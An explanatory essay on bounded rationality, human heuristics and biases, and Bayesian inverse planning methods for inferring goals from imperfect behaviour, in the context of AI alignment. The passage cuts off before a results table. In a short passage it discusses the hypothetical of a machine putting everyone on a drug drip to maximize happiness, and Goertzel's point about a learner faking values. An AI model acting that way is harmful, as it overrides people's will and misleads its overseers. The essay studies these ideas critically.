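# Bounded rationality and whether a machine with more computing capacity could model human goals and errors more accurately

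## What bounded rationality is, and what a less bounded machine would have to do

Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited time, information, memory and computation. All people face these limits. They take jobs without surveying all the jobs on offer, and they play chess without seeing how the game will end. The idea began in economics and psychology. It matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers want machines to learn people's goals from their behavior, which is partly the result of haste, ignorance and miscalculation. A machine with far more computing capacity than a human brain might infer people's goals despite these errors, but researchers disagree about whether it would and what else it would need.

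### Simon's model of limited choice

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his circumstances, has settled preferences and can calculate which course of action serves them best. The usual formal version of this figure maximizes expected utility. For each option *a* he lists the possible outcomes *s*, gives each a value V(*s*) and a probability P(*s* | *a*), and computes

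V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*),

the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Then he takes the option with the highest total.

To use the formula, the agent must be able to describe every outcome in advance, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. He must also rank all outcomes consistently, even when comparing one job's salary with another's climate and prestige, and he needs their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in any complex real situation, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. He named limits on information, computing capacity and the ability to predict, and proposed treating them as fixed conditions of the choice, much as a runner's top speed is. He admitted that his evidence for how people manage instead was mostly common experience.

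Simon thought people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at options one after another, and take the first that is good enough. This is called satisficing, a term that Schilirò (2018) credits to Simon, along with "bounded rationality". The threshold for good enough, called the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search usually ends.

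Simon's worked example is a man selling his house, who must accept or refuse each day's offers before he sees the next day's. A maximizer would set each day's acceptance price at the amount he could expect to get by waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and that he must sell on the last day. He can expect $15,000 on the last day, so on the day before he should refuse anything less. Half the time he will sell that day, for $17,500 on average, and otherwise he can expect $15,000 the next day. That averages $16,250, which is the least he should accept one day earlier, and he can work out the price for each preceding day in the same way. The calculation is easy for anyone who knows the distribution of future offers, but the ordinary seller doesn't. He starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers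 come in until he gets one he will take, without calculating any probabilities.

Settling for a good enough option can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he was able to analyze two test positions while examining fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

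The seller who takes $16,000 may well prefer $25,000, but he never had both offers in front of him at once. An observer who assumes that he was maximizing will draw false conclusions about what he values or what he expected. In chess, the player's goal is obvious, but his move can still be hard to predict. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking for another. If the position contains several, Simon noted, it is very hard to say which he will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which he examines them.

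### Lee Sedol's losing moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses the match to show that behaviour can mislead, because Lee made losing moves even though he wanted to win. Russell (2022) makes the same argument about chess in *If We Succeed*. Whoever loses a game has at some point made a move that led inevitably to a forced loss. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude from that move that the player preferred to lose.

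Some vocabulary helps to locate the mistake. A *reward function* is a formal statement of what an agent wants, giving a number to each outcome or state: for Lee, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. "I never thought I would lose," Lee told reporters after the first game, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*, and that was a belief about his opponent, since he had not expected the program to play so well. The *planner* is the process, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function and beliefs into actions. The observer sees the actions and has to work backwards, and Bayes' rule gives the way to do it:

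P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees anything. P(goal | action) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action. The planner determines P(action | goal), the probability that someone with that goal would act that way.

In an example with invented numbers, an observer is 99% sure that Lee wants to win, then sees him play a losing move when a winning one was available. If the observer's model contains only perfect planners, a player who wants to win never does this, so P(action | goal) is zero. The posterior for "wants to win" is then also zero, however strong the prior was. If the model instead assumes that a player who wants to win misses the right move one time in ten, and that a player who wants to lose finds a losing move nine times in ten, the posterior is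 about 92%. Both calculations are trivial, and the results differ only because of the assumption about the planner, so running the first model on a faster computer would produce the same wrong answer sooner.

A wrong model of how an agent plans can make its errors look like goals. Human spectators had the opposite problem with AlphaGo's moves. Irpan (2016) pointed out that when a Go program gives up points, either its search failed to notice the damage or it found that the sacrifice raised its chance of winning, for instance by making the rest of the game more predictable. He advised suspecting the latter whenever the program goes on to win. A spectator who thought AlphaGo wanted a big margin would have assumed the wrong reward function and counted good moves as blunders.

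### Predicting, inferring and judging

One job for a machine watching Lee is to predict his next move. For that it needs a good record of how people play, but it need not represent his goals. AlphaGo had something like this, because DeepMind trained part of it on the games of strong human players. According to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*, the algorithm predicted that one human in 10,000 would have tried Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the move that decided it in his favour. It would take many forecasts, checked against many moves, to show that the forecasting was bad, and this figure described human players in general rather than Lee in particular.

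To infer what Lee wanted, a machine would have to infer both his reward function and his planner, and his moves may not provide enough evidence to determine both. What he said and did outside the games provides some more. Fortune (2016) reported his remark that he would not trade his one win "for anything else in the world". He then asked to play Black in the fifth game. DeepMind's *Challenge Match* explains that he had already won with White and wanted to prove that he could win with Black as well. A machine that assumed his only goal was to win the game would have had to class this request as a mistake, because it gave AlphaGo the colour it did better with.

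Judging whether a move departs from a standard is different again, because someone has to supply the standard. If the standard is perfect play, a strong enough search can settle the question without considering what Lee was trying to do. A moral standard, meaning a rule, ideal or set of values for judging an act, is harder to apply. Suppose the standard is honest effort. A player bribed to lose could make the same move as a player who miscounted. Both moves fall short of perfect play, but only the bribed player falls short of honest effort, and nobody can tell the two players apart without some idea of what each was trying to do. Moral judgement may therefore need the goal inference as an input. It also needs someone to decide that honest effort is the right standard, which can't be worked out from the board.

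### What "less bounded" can mean

Russell warns against measuring a machine's capacity on a single scale. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. The present question requires separating at least three kinds of computing capacity, though one system may have all of them.

Deeper search means following more possible futures further ahead. It lets a machine identify losing moves, so it helps most with judging play against perfect play. More memory and data would let a machine store all of Lee's recorded games and find habits that no human opponent has noticed, which helps with prediction and provides more evidence for inferring his goals. A better-trained model of people represents how they actually choose, including their mistakes. A machine that searches deeply but has no model of people can detect Lee's error without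 being able to explain it, while one that has a good model of people but searches little may predict the error without recognizing it as one.

Every physical machine is bounded too. Russell puts the number of positions in Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and no computer will examine them all. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes how AlphaGo's limits showed in the game it lost to Lee. Once its estimated chance of winning had dropped, it began to play moves that made no sense, including threats that Lee could easily refute. A reasoning system must always stop its search before it is complete, and its conclusions can depend on where it stops. People and machines are both limited, but in different ways, so a machine that assumes people share its limits will misread them.

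### Does understanding come with intelligence?

One answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system will understand what people mean without special help. Richard Loosemore defended this view in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), responding to a well-known scenario in which a machine told to maximize human happiness puts everybody on a drug drip. He says such a machine would have to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet believe that benevolence might require doing violence to people against their will. It would also know that its own reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and its searches are cut off early. Loosemore argues that when its programmers objected, the machine ought to take the objection as evidence that it had gone wrong, since carrying on regardless would contradict what it knew about itself.

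Loosemore quotes the reply of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks that this imagines a ghost in the machine that reads the code and interprets it kindly, when there is only the code. An instruction to do what the programmers mean is more code, which programmers can also get wrong.

In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says that he does not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning but shares the intuition behind it. A system that could stack blocks on request, write a sonnet and discuss its choice of words would have shown a great command of context, and it would be odd for that command to vanish when the request was about happiness. Goertzel makes the more careful claim that a system will very likely come to hold human values if people teach it those values consistently, in real situations, as it grows to human-level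 intelligence. He argues that this is because having the values is simpler than faking them for a learner with limited resources. He makes it a condition that the system has little computing power to spare, so his argument gets weaker as the machine gets less bounded.

Both men also make a claim about conduct, and knowing what people want is not the same as acting on it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately aims for.

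Russell holds that a machine has to take account of people's actual cognitive mechanisms, which include more than slips. People cope with their limits by committing to large goals, such as writing an essay, and then working through smaller ones, so a machine that does not know which task a person is in the middle of will make little sense of the next keystroke. Russell says people can also be unsure of their own preferences, in two ways. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, cannot tell by thinking about it whether he will like it. Someone comparing two Go positions is unsure only because he cannot work out where each one leads. More computation would help a machine resolve the Go player's doubt for him, but for the durian it needs evidence, which Russell allows might be genetic and might reach the machine before the person.

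Tom Griffiths, who studies human cognition at Princeton University, similarly argues that a superintelligent system trying to work out what humans want would have to simulate what an agent with much tighter limits should do. Otherwise it might conclude from our failure to cure cancer that we are not interested in curing it. He compares this to how a parent has to build a model of a toddler's mind to understand the motive behind the toddler's strange behaviour.

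A very capable system could still build such a model for itself, which is roughly what Loosemore would expect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more doubtful. He thinks even unlimited computation would not remove the central difficulty, because someone would still have to say which parts of human behaviour are mistakes.

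## How limited people decide: heuristics and their errors

The one-in-ten error rate in the Lee Sedol example allows for mistakes but does not predict which ones he will make. To reproduce a person's actual mistakes, a model must also specify what information he starts from, what he does with it and in what order, and what makes him stop. Heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore some information or skip some computation, provide these details when they are fully specified.

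In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind for driving. Their simulated driver crosses a grid containing parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, where the car slips sideways 40% of the time. A planner that takes everything into account steers around the ice. The simulated driver first chooses which objects to represent, with a small penalty for each one, and then plans perfectly as if only those objects existed. With a strong bias to ignore ice, it drives over both patches and risks hitting the parked cars. The bias changes neither its goal nor its skill at planning, but an observer who assumed it had noticed the ice would conclude that it cared little about crashing.

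### Anchoring and adjustment

In an experiment described in their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person and asked whether the right answer was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

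In anchoring and adjustment, a person starts from a number, which may be irrelevant, and uses what he knows about the question to judge whether it is too high or too low. He adjusts it and checks again. According to *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, he stops at the first estimate that seems plausible. If he adjusts down from 65, he stops at the top of the plausible range, and if he adjusts up from 10, he stops at the bottom. His answer therefore stays too close to the starting number.

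The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study that gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. A student who multiplies only the first three numbers reaches 336 in the descending version and 6 in the ascending one, and must guess the rest. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the right answer is 40,320.

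People make a similar error with probabilities. They preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from 90% and don't adjust down far enough, and that the same habit makes planners too optimistic about projects in which many steps all have to succeed.

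If adjusting from an anchor takes effort, people with less mental capacity to spare should adjust less. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Epley and Gilovich found that mental load and time pressure contribute to insufficient adjustment. Grogginess apparently does not, since waking people at night did not magnify the anchoring bias in the *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* study.

### Availability

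People use the availability heuristic to judge how common something is. To compare the sizes of two categories, a person tries to recall examples of each and judges the one whose examples come to mind more easily to be larger. This usually works, because people generally recall examples of large categories faster than examples of small ones.

Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind leads to errors when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or more women. In some lists the men were more famous, and in others the women were. For every list, people wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

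The same thing happens when people have to imagine the examples. Ten people can form 45 committees of two and 45 of eight, since each choice of two members leaves out a different group of eight. But small committees are much easier to imagine, and the median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

Tversky and Kahneman did not specify exactly when a person using the availability heuristic stops recalling examples. The person might stop at the first example, or keep recalling for ten seconds and compare the totals. Anyone who programs the heuristic has to choose a stopping rule, and different rules can give different predictions.

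### Take-the-best

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) presents take-the-best, a heuristic for answering questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, and ranks them from most to least reliable.

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
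2. If you recognize both, recall what the most reliable cue tells you about each.
3. If one city has the feature and you don't know the other to have it, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's reliability, or validity, is how often it points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated it for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When one city had a team in the top soccer league and the other didn't, the city with the team was larger 87% of the time. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but it distinguished the cities in only 2% of comparisons.

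The stopping rule causes the systematic error, because once a cue has decided the choice, no number of weaker cues can reverse it. In one of their examples, take-the-best picks a city with two cues in its favour over a city with three, because one of the two is the best cue. They suggest that people often rank moral values in the same way, so that no amount of money makes up for killing someone.

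### Are these mistakes?

Tversky and Kahneman compared people's judgments with the laws of probability and described the differences as biases. Perhaps their best evidence is an experiment in which people had all the information they needed to answer correctly. They read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each described an engineer. Some people were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the group with more engineers, but the two sets of answers were nearly the same.

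One sketch, of a well-liked married man called Dick, was written to give no clue to his profession. People judged each profession 50% likely, whichever group they thought he came from. With no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on the group. So they knew how to use the proportions but ignored them when given a worthless description. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness, a third heuristic, in which people judge probability by resemblance. They didn't think carelessness was the cause, because paying people for accuracy had not reduced anchoring, and experienced researchers made similar mistakes when they relied on intuition.

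Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that representativeness and availability are labels rather than models. Psychologists have used representativeness to explain both why people expect black after a run of reds at roulette and why they expect a basketball player who has just scored several times to score again, so the label alone can't predict whether people will expect a streak to end or continue. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky had answered similar criticism by arguing that researchers can measure representativeness empirically, as they measure similarity, and need not define it in advance. That may be enough to interpret an experiment, but to predict a new judgement a machine needs a procedure it can run, so Gigerenzer and Brighton have the better argument on this point.

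He and Brighton also dispute a famous demonstration of availability. Tversky and Kahneman had asked people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Two-thirds of the participants wrongly chose the first position for most of the five, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But most consonants are more common in first position, and these five are exceptions. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer later tested a larger set of letters, and measured how many words people could recall in a fixed time and how quickly they recalled the first one. Neither measure predicted people's judgements of frequency.

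Gigerenzer's own view, ecological rationality, is that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. His best evidence is how well take-the-best performs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about German cities and tested them on all 3,403 possible pairs. Take-the-best chose correctly 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue, averaged 65.7%, even though its weights were set using the cities' real populations. Take-the-best looked up about six facts per comparison, compared with 20 for regression.

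Simulated people were sometimes better at picking the larger of two cities when they had heard of fewer cities. Suppose someone recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In roughly half of all pairs he recognizes just one city, and choosing it is right 80% of the time, a figure that Gigerenzer and Goldstein took from a pilot study of Chicago undergraduates. In the other pairs he guesses and is right half the time, so his overall accuracy is about 65%. Once he has heard of every city, he has to guess on every pair, and his accuracy falls to 50%.

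These results show that take-the-best would work for people who used it. To judge whether people actually use it, Gigerenzer and Goldstein mostly relied on other experiments, including one in which recognition predicted 90% to 100% of individual participants' choices.

Tversky and Kahneman could accept all this. They had written that heuristics are "in general ... quite useful", and success at comparing German cities does not justify an estimate that depends on a wheel of fortune. They also mostly checked whether judgements obeyed the laws of probability, while Gigerenzer counted correct answers. A machine built to detect human mistakes would find different ones depending on which measure it used.

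### How ignoring information can help

Take-the-best has also outperformed regression, in a comparison across 20 data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best predicted the second half better, even though regression had fitted the first half better. It used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

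They explain such results by splitting up a method's prediction error:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same method to many samples from the same source, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible rule can follow real patterns that a simple rule misses, so it has less bias, but it also follows accidents of the particular sample, which gives it more variance.

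As an invented example, suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 20/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. A flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 180/*n*. Noise is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Observations | Error of simple rule | Error of flexible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
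| 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The errors are equal when 4 + 20/*n* = 180/*n*, which gives *n* = 40. For smaller *n*, the simple rule predicts better, even though it is wrong on average and the flexible rule is not.

With a much faster computer but the same 20 observations, the flexible rule's error would still be 9, because the rule already fits the sample exactly and the error comes from the sample. Another 80 observations would reduce the error to 1.8. The computer could use its extra speed to test both rules on observations it had held back, and might then switch to the simple one, but that improvement would come from ignoring information.

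The same pattern appears in real data. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, was best at predicting temperatures on other days.

Simple rules are not better in general. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a more laborious version of the rule, because take-the-best had higher variance. Ignoring the connections between cues helps most often when observations are few and noisy. A machine predicting one person's behavior from 20 of his choices may well be in that position, however much computing power it has.

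### Resource rationality

A less-is-more effect is a reason to stop thinking even when thinking is free. Often, though, further thought would improve the answer and just isn't worth the time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build a theory on this. Resource rationality is the view that a mind's strategies make the best use of its limited computation, once the cost of thinking is counted. In simplified form, the best heuristic *h*\* is

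*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H* of { E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*h*)] }.

*H* is the set of heuristics that the person's brain can carry out, and *u* is how much he values the result. The cost is what he could have done with the same time and attention. E is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the heuristic for which the difference is largest. Nobody is supposed to solve this equation in his head, because that would use up the resources it is meant to save. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly solved it already, though not perfectly.

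Anchoring then follows from stopping early. Suppose someone is estimating the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries, and with unlimited thought he would settle on 25. Each round of thinking halves his distance from 25, and he thinks another round is worth the effort only if it removes more than 4 points of error. (These numbers are invented too.) If he starts at 65, the first three rounds remove 20, 10 and 5 points. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so he stops at 30. If he starts at 10, the first round removes 7.5 points and a second would remove only 3.75, so he stops at 17.5. He gives different answers even though his knowledge and goal are the same in both cases. If each round takes more effort and has to remove more than 12 points to be worthwhile, he stops at 45 and 10 instead.

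In reality he can't know how far he has to go, so he would have to learn from experience roughly how many rounds are worthwhile. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model that doesn't require knowing the distance. It draws random samples, starting from the anchor, and the bias appears when sampling stops before the new samples outweigh the anchor.

The derivation predicts that people will anchor most when delay is penalized and errors are not. Lieder and Griffiths varied both penalties in experiments, and the size of the bias changed with them, according to *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020).

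That is hard to reconcile with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment did not reduce anchoring. A defender of the theory could say that the payments were too small to make another round of adjustment worthwhile. Critics worry about exactly this kind of defence, because whatever a person does, a theorist can look for a cost of thinking that would have made it the best thing to do. Under Lieder and Griffiths' own procedure, researchers revise their assumptions about the mind's operations and costs when predictions fail. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, adds that a method for building models sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but doubts that it establishes how people ought to think.

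The best reply is to set the penalty for time spent on a decision before looking at the behaviour, as the anchoring experiments did, so that the theory can fail. In some experiments, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather to earn the most points per second, and people gather more than that. Lieder and Griffiths report this result and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present their approach as a way of turning assumptions about the mind into exact models, rather than as a new standard for judging people. Setting the penalty in advance seems a fair answer for the laboratory, where an experimenter can control it, but it helps less in explaining how someone chooses a job.

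*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the idea has nevertheless attracted people working on AI alignment. The simulated driver who ignores ice also follows a version of the equation, with a penalty for each object he keeps in mind. When Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer the biases of 1,000 such drivers from their routes, they inferred a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that a driver tends to pay attention to parked cars whatever his bias, so his route reveals little about it.

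### A theory learned from choices

A researcher can collect many choices and have a machine search for the theory that predicts them best, instead of assuming that people use a certain heuristic or try to save mental effort. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (*Science*, 2021). They used nearly 10,000 choice problems, each offering two gambles with different payoffs and probabilities.

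The researchers compared several kinds of theory, including expected utility and prospect theory, using neural networks to learn the details of each from the data. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give probabilities distorted weights. The researchers also trained less restricted networks, including one that had to value each gamble separately and one that could consider both gambles together. With enough data, the network that considered both together predicted choices best. People's valuation of a gamble therefore seems to depend on the alternative, which neither expected utility nor standard prospect theory allows.

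A network like that is hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for a simpler theory that predicted almost as well. Their theory has two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the make-up of the whole problem determines how much each one counts. So if someone turns down a gamble in one problem, an observer can't assume they would value it the same way in another. The theory predicts how often people will choose each gamble, but it doesn't show whether the other gamble has confused them or given them a good reason to choose differently.

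## How a machine infers a goal from imperfect behaviour

To infer what people want, a machine needs a model in which the goal is a separate part, so that it can try different goals. Inverse planning infers an agent's goals this way, by working out which goals would make the agent's planner produce the observed actions.

Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, gives the example of someone who watches a friend cook and wants to help. The observer thinks of dishes the friend might be making and imagines the next few steps of each. Once the friend has made dough, the observer considers only baked goods and imagines the next few steps for those. Sliced apples would then suggest an apple pie, and pecans would suggest a pecan pie.

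To infer a person's goal, a machine starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal, it runs a model of how people plan to estimate how likely someone with that goal would be to do what the person did. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats the procedure each time the person acts. If the candidates are reward functions, researchers usually call the task inverse reinforcement learning.

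### The Boltzmann model

The machine's conclusions depend on its model of the planner. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all available actions. The coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With β = 1 and two options, she picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 99% of the time if it is worth 5 more.

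The formula is popular because it describes a person's errors with a single number. It also never gives an action a probability of zero, so one blunder can't permanently rule out a goal, as it did for the observer who assumed that Lee Sedol was a perfect player. Researchers still use it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), for example, scores how rational a series of actions would be for each candidate goal and converts the scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution.

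The Boltzmann formula leaves out the work of finding a good option. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) points out that the formula bases an action's probability on its true value, not on how hard that value is to estimate. A traveller who chose this way would be just as likely to take a route through a confusing maze as an equally long route in plain view. She would behave like someone who has worked everything out and then sometimes slips, so she would rarely make a serious mistake, whereas someone who has not looked far enough ahead can make the same serious mistake every time.

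### Two stars

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traveller in a maze that may contain an orange star and a blue star. She goes to the blue star when it is the only one, and to the orange star when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, she goes to the blue one.

Suppose the orange star is 6 steps away, the blue star is 2 steps away, and each step reduces her payoff by 1. The star she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. The observer knows all this except which star she prefers, and gives each possibility a prior of one half. She goes to the blue star.

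The first observer uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and assumes that she sees the whole maze. If she prefers orange, going there is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and going to blue is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the chance that she goes to blue is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If she prefers blue, the two values are −2 and 8, and she is almost certain to go to blue. The posterior is therefore

P(prefers orange | went to blue) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 1.00) ≈ 0.11.

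The second observer assumes an even chance that she sees only 3 steps ahead. In that case she doesn't know about the orange star and always takes the blue one, whichever she prefers. The chance that someone who prefers orange goes to blue is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.56, and the posterior probability that she prefers orange is 0.56 / (0.56 + 1.00), or about 0.36.

If she makes the same choice ten times, the first observer's probability that she prefers orange falls to about 6 in 10 billion. The second observer's falls only to about one third, provided that her lookahead is the same on every trip. The second observer started with four equally likely hypotheses, which paired a preference for either star with the ability or inability to see far. Ten trips to blue practically rule out the hypothesis that she prefers orange and can see it. The other three remain equally likely, and she prefers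 orange in one of them.

If she really is short-sighted and would rather have the orange star, more data has made the first observer certain of something false. The first observer's model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. The second observer is still unsure, and a hundred more trips of the same kind would not help. Moving the orange star to 3 steps away, where she can see it, would help. If she then chose it, the second observer's probability would jump from one third to over 99%. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) develops a similar idea into a method for selecting the environments that will reveal most about how a person's limited planning works.

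Small assumptions about her limits also affect the inference. If the second observer assumed that her lookahead varied at random from trip to trip, ten trips to blue would reduce the probability to 0.3%, because she would be unlikely to miss the orange star ten times in a row.

### False beliefs and temptation

People also fail to get what they want because they have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, included both in their model of how a person plans. They mention a man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model in which smoking is his goal could predict his next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what he values.

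Hyperbolic discounting is a way to model temptation. A reward delayed by *d* counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the café is worth 10 to her and the donuts 6, that *k* is 1 per step, and that she starts 5 steps from the café and 3 from the donuts. At the start the café counts for 10/6, or 1.7, and the donuts for 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for 6 and the café, still 2 steps away, counts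 for only 10/3, or 3.3, so she stops for donuts. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her valuation will change. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

Their program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random noise, and calculates how probable each combination is, given the route. From Alice's route it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's route passes a noodle shop that has closed, the program also assigns some probability to her having wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

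Evans and colleagues then gave the program three outings by one person, who ate donuts twice and took a longer route to the café once. A model without temptation inferred that he preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Their model, which included temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the sample is too small to rule out an even split.

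Another of their experiments is more convincing. They asked 71 people to explain in their own words a route like Alice's or Beth's, without telling them what the walker knew or liked. For each route, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three ranked highest by the model. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences in both people's answers and the model's results, which makes sense, because temptation explains the route only if the café is better than the donuts by just the right amount. The comparison shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but it can't show that either are right about a real walker. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

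### Planning only as far ahead as the person

Evans and colleagues could check every combination because their world was a small grid. In larger worlds, a machine may be unable to work out the best plan for even one goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by assuming that the person doesn't work out the best plan either. Their simulated person searches for a plan until a search budget runs out, follows a partial plan to a promising spot, and plans again on arrival or when something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, and very long searches are rare.

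Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) represents the observer's uncertainty with a set of particles, each a guess at the person's goal and partial plan. When the person acts, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the particles that fit what happened. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with little weight. It can also propose new goals and plans, in case it has dropped the right ones. The posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

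This saves a lot of work, because the machine never plans further ahead than its simulated person does. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told Gordon that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a complete Boltzmann policy for every goal before processing any of the person's actions. They also ran this baseline with hints, which listed in advance the situations the person would pass through. The four tasks were driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting a gem in a maze with locked doors, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per step.

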